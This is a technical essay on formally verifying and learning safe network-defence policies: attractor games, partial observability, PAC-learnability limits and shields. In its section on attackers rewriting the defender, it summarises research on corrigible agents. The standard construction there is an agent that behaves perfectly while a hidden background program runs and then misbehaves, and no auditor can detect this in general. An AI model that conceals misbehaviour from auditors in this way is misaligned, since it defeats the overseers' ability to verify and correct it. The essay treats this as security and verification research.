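The densely linked network and the one without the bypass have almost equal winning regions, but the defender keeps 22.7% of machines clean in the first and 80.7% in the second. The defender has the same ways of avoiding a violation in both because the links do not affect any of its actions, but they do affect how fast an intruder spreads. The attacker can compromise a machine in one move, while the defender needs two to clean it, one to isolate it and one to restore it. In the densely linked network, nearly every clean machine is within reach of an infected one. Without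 the bypass, the intruder has to take the web server before spreading further.

The safety rule does not set a minimum number of clean machines, so it can hold even when the intruder controls most of the network. The percentages also come from particular learners, which still chose a random permitted move about a tenth of the time, and better learners might get different results.

A very simple defence wins in all five versions, so the positive verdicts are less impressive than they look. The defender isolates the backup server on its first turn and never reconnects it. After that, it fixes any machine the attacker destroys and otherwise does nothing. The attacker can neither spread to an isolated machine nor destroy it, so the database and backup servers are never both in a bad state. Four machines remain active, and the attacker can destroy only one per turn, so at least three are active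 when the defender repairs the damage. This argument does not depend on how the machines are linked, which also explains why Hsain and Almuhammadi found all 90 further, randomly generated networks defensible.

Few owners would accept a backup server that is offline forever. The rule allows this because it depends only on how many machines are active, not which ones. An availability clause like those discussed earlier, with a deadline for particular servers, would rule out this defence, but the owner would then have to solve the game again.

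The limit of two Destroy actions might be reasonable for a single intrusion, but not for all time, so the version without the limit is more relevant to a lasting guarantee. That version is still defensible. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker's moves can only enlarge the defender's winning region or leave it unchanged. To impose such a restriction, the designer has to remove the excluded moves from the graph. If positions after a third Destroy action were part of $U$ instead, the attacker could win by exceeding the limit, and the attractor would cover the whole game.

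### Twenty machines

The running time is proportional to the size of the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of machines. Twenty machines with five statuses each have $5^{20}$ combinations, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. With the same safety rule and attacker limit, that makes about $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ positions. Storing one bit for each would take about 570 terabytes. Hsain and Almuhammadi's laptop took about five seconds to build the graph for 150,000 positions, and at that rate it would take 4,800 years for twenty machines. The 37 machines in the trial by Nyberg and colleagues would have $7 \times 10^{25}$ status combinations.

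The owner can sometimes prove that a lasting defence exists without finding the whole winning region. It is enough to find a set of positions that contains the start, contains no forbidden position, and always lets the defender answer the attacker's move without leaving the set. The argument about isolating the backup server defines such a set in a few sentences, and it also works for 20 machines if at least 18 must stay active. Finding such a set takes insight or luck, and failing to find one does not prove that no defence exists. To prove that, the owner has to find a strategy with which the attacker always wins, or run the attractor computation until it reaches the starting position.

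### Adding chance

In the five-machine game, the result of every action is certain. Real exploits and repairs sometimes fail. The designer can represent this with a third type of position, where chance determines what happens next.

If violations must have probability zero, the designer can treat chance as a second attacker and add a chance position to the attractor if at least one of its possible outcomes is already inside. This rule is strict enough to put every cell in the attractor for the patrol robot of Ehlers and colleagues, because the robot can crash from any cell, however unlikely a crash is.

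If the owner accepts some risk, the computation has to find the lowest probability of violation that the defender can guarantee. Call it $v(s)$. It is 1 in $U$, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if the defender moves,} \\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if the attacker moves,} \\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{if chance moves,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the possible next positions. The usual method starts with 0 everywhere outside $U$ and applies the equation repeatedly. After $k$ passes, each value is the probability of a violation within $k$ moves when both sides play as well as possible. These values rise towards the infinite-horizon answer but may never reach it.

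This makes it dangerous to stop when the values seem to have settled. Suppose a position leads to a violation with probability 0.0001 per move and otherwise stays the same. The first pass gives 0.0001 and the second 0.00019999. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.0001 would then report a risk of 0.02%, although the true risk is 100%. A sound computation also needs an upper bound on the risk, and it should stop only when the two bounds are close.

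### When the intruder is hidden

In the five-machine model, a machine counts as compromised when it has an intruder the defender does not know about. But both players see the full position in the game, so the defender can respond to an intrusion it supposedly has not noticed. Hsain and Almuhammadi describe a sample play in which the defender isolates the database server immediately after the attacker takes it over, without monitoring it first. They say their framework covers only systems that both players can fully observe.

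A defender that sees only alerts has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the system might be in. After action $a$ and alert $o$, a belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \eta \sum_s b(s)\, P(o, s' \mid s, a),$$

where $P(o, s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ and seeing $o$, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Even a system with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program cannot go through them one by one as it did with positions.

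No algorithm can decide, for every planning problem in which the agent may not observe the full state, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. The same holds for deciding whether some policy avoids certain states indefinitely with probability above a threshold, which is the defender's task. Their proof adapts a result about probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between states as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. An agent that receives no observations faces the same problem, with actions in place of symbols.

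The difficulty exists even without an intelligent attacker. Madani and colleagues assume a single agent in a system with known, fixed probabilities, so a defender that knew its attacker's strategy exactly would still have the same problem. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes that even approximating the best probability of reaching a target is undecidable in general.

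Whether a defender can guarantee safety with certainty remains decidable, because the answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities. If the intruder might be on the database server, a perfectly safe defender has to allow for it, whether the chance is 50% or one in a billion. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses this for agents that must reach a target while avoiding bad states. If such an agent can succeed from one belief, it can succeed from every other belief with the same possible states. A finite system has finitely many such sets, so the designer can make each set a position, put every set that contains a forbidden state into $U$, and compute the attractor as before. Attacker moves and chance events both add states to the set of possibilities.

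The number of sets of possible states grows exponentially with the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of machines in doubt. Suppose the defender of the five-machine network can see which machines are isolated, destroyed or detected, but cannot tell clean machines from compromised ones. If all five are in doubt, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible states and $2^{32} - 1$ non-empty sets of them, or about 4.3 billion. With twenty machines in doubt, the number of sets has more than 300,000 digits. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that exponential time is enough to decide whether an agent can stay safe forever with certainty, and whether it has any chance of doing so.

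In a finite system where the only task is to avoid bad states, deciding whether a perfectly safe strategy exists also settles whether the risk can be made as close to zero as the owner likes. *Revelations* (2024) proves that if no strategy is certain to succeed in such a system, then every strategy fails with at least some fixed probability $\alpha > 0$. This doesn't hold for an agent that has to reach a target. Its probability of success may get arbitrarily close to 1 even when no strategy is certain to succeed, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it can get that close.

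The question can also be easy for a particular network even when the general problem is hard. In the five-machine network, isolating the backup server and fixing destroyed machines works even if the defender doesn't know which machines are compromised, because it only has to notice when a machine goes offline. The network therefore remains defensible when the intruder is hidden, and showing this doesn't require searching billions of sets.

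Limiting the defender's memory can also make the search easier. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm* starts with memoryless policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone, and then allows a small amount of memory. Finding a memoryless policy that reaches a target with certainty is only as hard as many scheduling and routing puzzles, which existing solvers often handle well. Any policy the solver finds is valid, but if it finds none, a defender with more memory might still succeed.

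Another option is to restrict the system. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies systems whose observations occasionally disclose the exact state, and shows that success probabilities can then be computed in exponential time. The highest probability of success equals the highest probability of reaching and recognising a state from which success is certain. A network owner might try to build a similar system using regular forensic checks that an intruder cannot fool.

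Most networks can't be guaranteed safe with certainty, and the owner in the previous section asked only for a 99% chance of safety over 365 days. Because the period is fixed, a finite model has finitely many possible histories, so whether a defence can meet this target is decidable in principle. But with 6.3 million decisions in the year, no computer could list all the histories.

### Games that researchers can solve

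Discounting makes approximation possible over an infinite horizon because distant rewards hardly count. If the loss per step is at most 1, ignoring everything after step $N$ changes the discounted value by at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 917 steps are enough for an error below 0.01. At five seconds a step, that is only 76 minutes, so even an accurate discounted value is weak evidence of lasting safety. Whether the best discounted value meets a given threshold is still undecidable, as Madani and colleagues also showed. If the best value lies exactly on the threshold, no approximation can establish that it does.

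With two players, hidden information causes a further problem because the defender has to estimate what the attacker knows, including what the attacker thinks the defender knows, and so on without end. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions and alerts. The attacker can then work out the defender's belief, and the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is the defender's next action, since both act at the same time.

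This assumption is cautious, since an intruder may have inside information and the defender cannot tell how much. In a zero-sum game, a strategy that guarantees some expected value against a fully informed attacker guarantees at least that value against a less informed one.

Horák and colleagues prove that the value of such a game is a convex function of the defender's belief, and that repeated updates converge to this function. Their practical algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the function. It plays out likely sequences of moves, tightens both bounds at the beliefs it reaches, and stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough. They then extract a strategy whose expected value is within a chosen error of the best possible. The largest games they solved had about 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. The five-machine network, with 3,125 status combinations, would fit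 within this size, but a sixth machine would raise the count to 15,625. They mention later work that compresses the beliefs for a cybersecurity problem and solves larger games, but without the theoretical guarantee.

Either assumption can be relaxed, but doing so brings other limitations. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, drop the assumption of a fully informed attacker and still prove that their algorithm gets within any chosen error of the best value in finite time. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* drops discounting, but assumes that the less informed player is penalised for every step until it reaches a target. This suits a defender hunting an intruder it can permanently evict, but not one that must keep watch indefinitely, because that task has no target that would end the game.

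Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, simplify the attacker instead. They derive a formal model of CAGE 2, the simulated 13-machine network, from its source code. The attacker follows a given strategy, so the defender is the only decision-maker, though it still cannot see the true state. At each step, their program simulates many possible futures before picking an action. It uses a graph of causes and effects to skip combinations of actions that cannot be better than simpler ones.

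Hammar and colleagues prove that the program's choices converge to an optimal strategy as search time increases. In tests, the program matched the best learned defenders with less than 15 seconds of search, while those defenders had trained for hours. "Optimal" here means the highest expected reward against that attacker in that simulator, which does not guarantee that the defender avoids violations forever.

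None of these methods determines whether a defender can protect a large network forever against a hidden and adaptive attacker. Horák and colleagues come closest in their treatment of the attacker, but they discount the future and handle only a few thousand states. All of these results also assume the model is known, so an owner who has to learn it from data faces additional errors.

### When the attacker can rewrite the defender

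So far we have assumed that the attacker cannot tamper with the defender. But an intruder with administrator rights might be able to replace the defender's software, and the owner would then want to know whether the altered program is still safe.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigible agents, which accept correction and let people shut them down. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an adversary has modified, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof builds on the halting problem: no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. The standard argument for this kind of result uses an agent that behaves perfectly while it runs some other program in the background, and misbehaves as soon as that program stops. A test that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave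 could also tell whether any program will stop, which is impossible.

The obstacle disappears when the horizon is finite, because an auditor can follow the agent's behaviour up to the last step. Nayebi proves that an auditor can then certify safety in randomised polynomial time, meaning that the procedure makes random choices and its running time does not grow exponentially. The auditor can also convince others of the result without revealing the agent's inner workings.

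Nayebi's negative result applies to arbitrary programs, whose memory has no fixed limit. A defender with fixed weights and limited memory, in a finite network, is a finite system, so in principle a computer could check all its possible behaviour. But the result does apply once an attacker can install any program. An owner can avoid judging such a program by adding to $U$ every position in which the attacker can change the defender's code. The machine that runs the defender then becomes one more machine to protect, and the attractor computation shows whether the defender can keep the attacker out of it.

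## What a finite amount of training can establish

The attractor computation works only if the owner can list every possible move and chance event in the system. Otherwise, the owner must learn the system's behaviour from samples, in a simulator or on the network itself. The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After $N$ samples, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because these are unknown.

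Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no learner can give this guarantee for a defender that must stay safe forever. Their theorem covers every objective in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing properties of whole runs. LTL formulas combine statements about single states with operators such as $\mathsf{G}$ (at every step) and $\mathsf{F}$ (at some step). For example, "never enter the unsafe state $q$" is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg q$, and "eventually reach $h$" is $\mathsf{F}\,h$. A policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

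According to the theorem of Yang and colleagues, an LTL objective is PAC-learnable in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "No violation in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "no violation ever" is not, because a run that has been safe for a billion steps can still fail at the next one. Alur and colleagues showed at about the same time that at least one safety requirement is not PAC-learnable, but the theorem is stronger because it covers every formula that isn't finitary.

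### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two small environments, $M_1$ and $M_2$. In both, the defender starts in a safe state $g$ and has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Under either action, it stays in $g$ with probability $1-p$ and leaves with probability $p$. In $M_1$, the exit under $a_1$ leads to $h$, where the defender stays safe forever, and the exit under $a_2$ leads to the forbidden state $q$, which it can never leave. In $M_2$, the two destinations are swapped. A defender that always picks the action leading to $h$ never has a violation, but one that always picks the action leading to $q$ is certain to have one eventually, however small $p$ is.

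No policy can be close to optimal in both environments. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be a policy's probabilities of never entering $q$ in $M_1$ and $M_2$. The defender leaves $g$ at the same rate in both environments, whichever actions it takes. If it picks $a_1$ at the step when it leaves, it never enters $q$ in $M_1$ but does enter it in $M_2$, and the reverse holds for $a_2$. It eventually leaves with probability 1, so $V_1 + V_2 = 1$. The best possible value in each environment is 1, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, a policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best in at most one of them.

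Now suppose that none of the $N$ samples shows an exit from $g$. Such samples are equally likely in both environments, so the learner can only guess. Its chance of outputting a good policy for $M_1$ and its chance of outputting a good one for $M_2$ add up to at most 1, so one of these chances is at most 1/2. The probability that all $N$ samples miss the exit is at least $(1-p)^N$. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. The guarantee requires this to be at most $\delta$, which gives

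$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound works out as follows. The last column assumes one sample every five seconds, as in the eight-machine network.

| Exit probability $p$ | Samples needed | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | about 2,300 | 3.2 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.3 million | 133 days |
| $10^{-9}$ | 2.3 billion | 365 years |

Since $p$ is unknown, no $N$ is enough. Whatever number the designer picks, the learner misses the standard if $p$ is small enough.

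A simulator can produce samples much faster, but it contains a one-in-a-billion event only if its designer put the event there, and a designer who knows about the event does not need to discover it by sampling. Starting the simulator from any state does not help either, because the proof already assumes that the learner can try any action in any state without first reaching that state through play.

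To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a run whose verdict can still change after any number of steps. For $\mathsf{G}\,\neg q$, this is a run that has been safe so far. They then build larger versions of $M_1$ and $M_2$ in which a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches $h$, so the same bound applies.

They also tested 15 existing algorithms for LTL objectives, which combine five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules. One task was to reach $h$ in an environment of this kind. They varied $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each $p$, the success rate climbed towards 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of $p$ took more samples. A grid with traps gave similar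 results. An owner who does not know $p$ cannot tell what success rate to expect from a given number of samples.

The bound that Yang and colleagues prove on the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/p$, although they write that the number grows exponentially as $p$ falls. A learner that repeats one action until it leaves $g$ also needs about $1/p$ samples on average. Yang and colleagues may call the growth exponential only because their experiment reduced $p$ by the same factor each time, and growth in proportion to $1/p$ looks exponential on such a scale. The experiment adds little to the proof because its smallest $p$ is more than 600,000 times the hazard of 1.6 in a billion that the owner of the eight-machine network could accept.

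### Why discounted reward is learnable

Discounted reward also covers infinitely many steps, yet it is PAC-learnable in all environments. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, trace the difference to continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can treat it as a task that ends after $H$ steps. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, $H$ can be the 917 steps mentioned earlier. For "never enter $q$", two runs can be identical for any finite number of steps and still have values of 1 and 0, so the objective is not uniformly continuous.

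The simulation lemma shows how errors in a learned model affect the discounted value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Suppose also that, from any state, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon_T$. Then the value $V$ of any policy in the real system and its value $\hat V$ in the model satisfy

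$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last term contains a square because the model can make a new transition error at every step, over an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each error can affect all the reward still to come. The best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in the real system by at most twice this bound.

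Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with the tightest possible bound,

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$ and exact rewards, the original lemma bounds the error at 9,990, although no policy can have a return above 1,000. The new bound is 909. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further progress has to come from training the model differently, because better analysis of the gap cannot help much.

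Lobel and Parr use an example that closely resembles the defence problem to prove that their bound is tight. In one system, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever. In the other, it falls with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ per step into a trap where it earns nothing. The worrying case for a defender is a real system with a trap that the model lacks. Discounting in effect ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so the trap raises this probability.

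Suppose the trap has probability $p = 10^{-6}$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. The trap raises the chance that the reward stops at a given step from 1% to 1.000099% and lowers the value from 100 to 99.99. The effect is small because the run almost certainly ends before the agent falls in. Without discounting, the agent is certain to fall in eventually, so the same missing transition changes the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0.

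For a constant hazard $p$, the discounted risk is

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \approx \frac{p}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is much smaller than } 1-\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an acceptable error of 0.01, a learner can ignore any hazard below 0.0001 and needs only enough samples to find the larger ones. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this threshold shrinks to zero.

### How many samples learning takes

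The sharpest results assume a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. For discounted reward with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the standard result is that

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number by 1,000. Part of the increase is a matter of scale, because the largest possible total reward also rises tenfold. Keeping the error at the same percentage of that total takes only ten times as many samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) notes that methods which never build a model of the system can also achieve the optimal rate for discounted reward, while earlier ones fell short for average reward.

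The average-reward setting has no discount factor, and the number of samples needed depends instead on the bias function. This function measures how much the reward collected early on differs between starting states, relative to the long-run average (*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Let $K$ be the span of this function for an optimal policy, meaning the gap between its highest and lowest values. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) credits Zurek and Chen (2024) with a nearly optimal sample complexity of $SAK/\varepsilon^2$ for weakly communicating systems, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

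A permanent violation breaks this condition because no action leads back from the forbidden state. The rate is therefore relevant to a defender that can repair the damage, but not to one that must prevent an irreversible data leak. For learning under a long-run constraint, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* also proves a lower bound that grows with the transient time, the time the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Settling takes $1/p$ steps on average in $M_1$ and $M_2$, so the required number of samples again depends on the unknown $p$.

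Earlier methods needed to know the span in advance to achieve the optimal rate. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) removes this requirement, although the number of samples still depends on the span. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* considers a learner whose policy must also work if the transition probabilities shift slightly. It proves that the ordinary span does not determine the span for this harder task, so a system that is easy to learn may be hard to learn robustly.

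### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

Suppose the owner knows that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$. If an action can take the system out of a given set of states, the probability that $n$ tries of that action all stay inside the set is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. For $p_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, 3 million tries without an exit reduce this bound to about 5%. The learner needs that many tries of each action it relies on, in every state of the set where it wants to stay. The owner must know $p_{\min}$ from some other source, because no finite amount of data can establish that nothing rarer can happen. The assumption is reasonable for a protocol whose documentation specifies every random choice, but not for a company network that might install a compromised update.

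Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, guess the minimum instead. Stage $k$ of their algorithm sets $p_{\min}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ all to $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess for $p_{\min}$ is low enough and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, every successful stage outputs an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The proof is for reaching a target, but solving that task is enough to solve other LTL objectives, including safety.

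The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached this point. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower limit on the gap between policies, but with 10 states, 2 actions and all probabilities in tenths, that limit is about $10^{-58}$, and $\varepsilon$ does not fall that low until stage 193. In practice, the algorithm's policies stopped improving much sooner, at stage 2 in the median case across nine standard benchmarks. On the benchmark the paper describes in detail, however, the upper and lower bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16. So a learner can have an optimal policy long before it has the proof that a guarantee requires.

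In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) assume that the designer knows the system's recurrence time $T$, the number of steps after which a run has very probably shown its long-run behaviour. Under a fixed policy, a finite system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps revisiting every state. Each policy therefore has a smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run visits every state of some such set at least twice. $T$ is the largest of these numbers over all policies that assign one fixed action to each state.

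The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold, it assumes the action leads straight to permanent success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, runs the policy for $T$ steps, updates its counts and repeats. The optimistic assumption steers it towards actions it has not tried enough. It stops when every action in every state its policy can reach within $T$ steps has met the threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the number of steps at which its current policy is more than $9\varepsilon$ from the best grows at most as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors.

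These numbers are large even for toy problems. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. The model had 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and the program took about 40 minutes. This much training guarantees only, with 90% confidence, that the policy's success probability is within 0.3 of the best possible. Perez and colleagues never observed a run that ended with a suboptimal policy, though.

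Rare events also make $T$ itself large. In $M_1$ and $M_2$ with $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $T$ is about 3 million steps. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on $T$ for designers who know only $p_{\min}$, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For the 12-state grid, the bound is about 22 billion, while the true value of $T$ is 19.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) addresses turn-based two-player games, which are closer to the defender's situation. It relies on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. This distance also grows when the decisive transitions are rare.

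### Weaker claims that are learnable

If the guarantee has to hold only for a fixed period, the requirement is finitary, so the owner does not need to know any probabilities. In $M_1$ and $M_2$, a policy's chances of a violation within $H$ steps in the two environments add up to $1-(1-p)^H$. If this sum is at most $2\varepsilon$, a defender that picks actions at random is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both. For a year of 6.3 million decisions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this condition holds for any $p$ below about 3.2 in a billion. For larger $p$, the earlier argument about guessing still applies. With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner therefore needs at least about 720 million samples to check a single state in the worst case.

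For the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues use an existing algorithm whose sample bound includes the term $|S|^2|A|H^4/\varepsilon$. For a one-year period, $H^4/\varepsilon$ alone is more than $10^{29}$. The bound is an upper limit, and the number of samples actually needed may be much lower, but it shows how little "PAC-learnable" can mean in practice. The guarantee also covers nothing after the last step of the fixed period, because finite versions of LTL cannot express properties of infinite sequences, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes.

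Another option is a best-effort guarantee, in which the algorithm stops when its time runs out and reports the accuracy it has achieved. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that returns a policy with its own $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ can be 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

Unless the owner knows something more about the system, a best-effort bound can't prove a chance above zero of staying safe forever, however many clean samples there are. After a million clean tries of an action, the confidence limit that Palasamudram and colleagues use still allows a probability of up to 0.14% that the next try leads somewhere new, at 95% confidence. A limit designed for clean samples lowers this to 0.0003%. But if even that small probability is of reaching a violation, repeating the action forever is certain to cause one eventually.

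The designer can also discount the property itself. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each operator a random deadline, so that "always safe" becomes "safe until the deadline". Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that such objectives are PAC-learnable. However, the deadline brings back the bias towards policies that fail late. Other methods include a parameter that brings the objective closer to the original formula as the parameter approaches a limit. For two of these methods, the learned policy is already optimal for the original formula at some value short of the limit. But this value depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer cannot compute it without knowing them.

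### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem concerns learners that must succeed in every environment. It does not rule out a guarantee for a known network or a restricted class of networks, nor does it show that learned policies are bad. In $M_1$ and $M_2$, for example, an owner who knows that $a_1$ can never lead to $q$ needs no samples.

Safety with certainty does not depend on transition probabilities, so an owner who can list the possible transitions can compute the winning region directly and use training only to improve performance within it. The list may include attacks and accidents that can never happen, but it must include all those that can, even moves that an attacker never made during training.

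The theorem implies that any claim of lasting safety needs a premise that did not come from the training runs. It is not an argument against using reinforcement learning for defence.

### From tables to neural networks

The algorithms of Perez et al. and Palasamudram et al. count how many times the learner has tried each action in each state. The proofs depend on these counts, which show what the learner has not tried enough, but an ordinary policy network does not keep them.

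*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how bad the worst case is when a learner must find a nearly optimal policy in a given class $\Pi$, such as the policies that a neural network can represent. For some classes, even a learner with a generative model needs a number of samples proportional to at least

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |X|A\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $H$ is the length of an episode. Five actions over 100 steps give $A^H \approx 10^{70}$. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. With the 52-bit inputs of CAGE 2, $|X|A$ is the smallest of the three but still above $10^{16}$, against the 2.5 million steps for which Bates and colleagues trained. Real tasks are usually much easier than the worst case, but a guarantee then has to state what makes them easier and show that the network in question has this property.

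One such property is linearity. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a rate of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ for systems whose transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features. This rate no longer depends on the number of states. However, a deep neural network learns its own features during training, and a company network's transitions and rewards may not be linear in any small set of features. The survey's standard setting is also an episode of fixed length, so this result does not provide lasting safety.

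Deep learning also weakens the argument that training converges. In each pass of the usual update, a neural network has to fit the new values with a limited set of shared weights, which can add more error than discounting removes. Because the weights are shared, training on ordinary traffic can also change the response to a rare attack.

Statistical tests of the finished policy are valid whatever method produced it. Once the weights are fixed, the number of test runs needed does not depend on the size of the neural network. If the chance of a violation within a year were above 1%, the probability that 299 independent simulated years would all be free of violations would be below 5%. At one decision every five seconds, those 299 years contain about 1.9 billion decisions. Perez and colleagues show that finite runs can also estimate a fixed policy's probability of success over unlimited time,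 but the tester must know the recurrence time. Without it, 299 years free of violations support a claim only about one year against the attacker in the simulator.

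## Restricting the defender to safe actions

A designer can obtain a lasting safety guarantee without proving anything about the neural network by limiting which actions the network can take. A component called a shield uses a model of the system to determine which actions are safe in the current state, and the defender can take only those. Training then affects how well the defender does its job, but not whether it stays safe. Control engineers call a similar component for systems with continuous states a safety filter.

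### How a shield works

The designer first computes the winning region $W$, for example with the attractor method. For each state $s$ in $W$, the safe actions are

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : \text{every state that can follow } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

The states that can follow $a$ include the results of every attacker reply and every chance event in the model.

A shield can enforce this list in three ways. It can mask the unsafe actions, so the network chooses only among safe ones. It can let the network choose any action and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If actions are numbers, such as steering angles, it can project an unsafe choice onto the safe set by picking the nearest safe value.

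Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that masking is simple with several common learning algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacement works with any algorithm but can slow learning, because the network explores less. They advise crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out, since the network may otherwise associate the reward with the wrong action.

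Safety follows by induction. The defender starts in $W$. If it is in $W$ at step $t$, it has at least one action that keeps it there, so $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is not empty. The shield makes the defender take an action from this set, so it is still in $W$ at step $t+1$, whatever the attacker and chance do. Since $W$ contains no forbidden states, a violation never occurs. Every hazard $h_t$ is therefore exactly zero, and the survival product $S_T$ equals 1 for every $T$.

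This argument holds whatever the network's weights are, including when they are random or still changing during training. It holds even if the attacker has a copy of the network and can predict every choice. The argument's premise comes from the model. The theorem of Yang and colleagues shows that training runs cannot supply this premise.

### A state with two safe actions

In the earlier variant of the five-machine network, where the only route to the backup server is through the database server, suppose the attacker controls the gateway and the database server. The attacker has used both of its Destroy actions, and the defender has repaired the damage, so all five machines are active. It is the defender's turn.

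| Defender's action | What the attacker can do next | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Take the backup server, which breaks the rule | No |
| Monitor any machine | The same | No |
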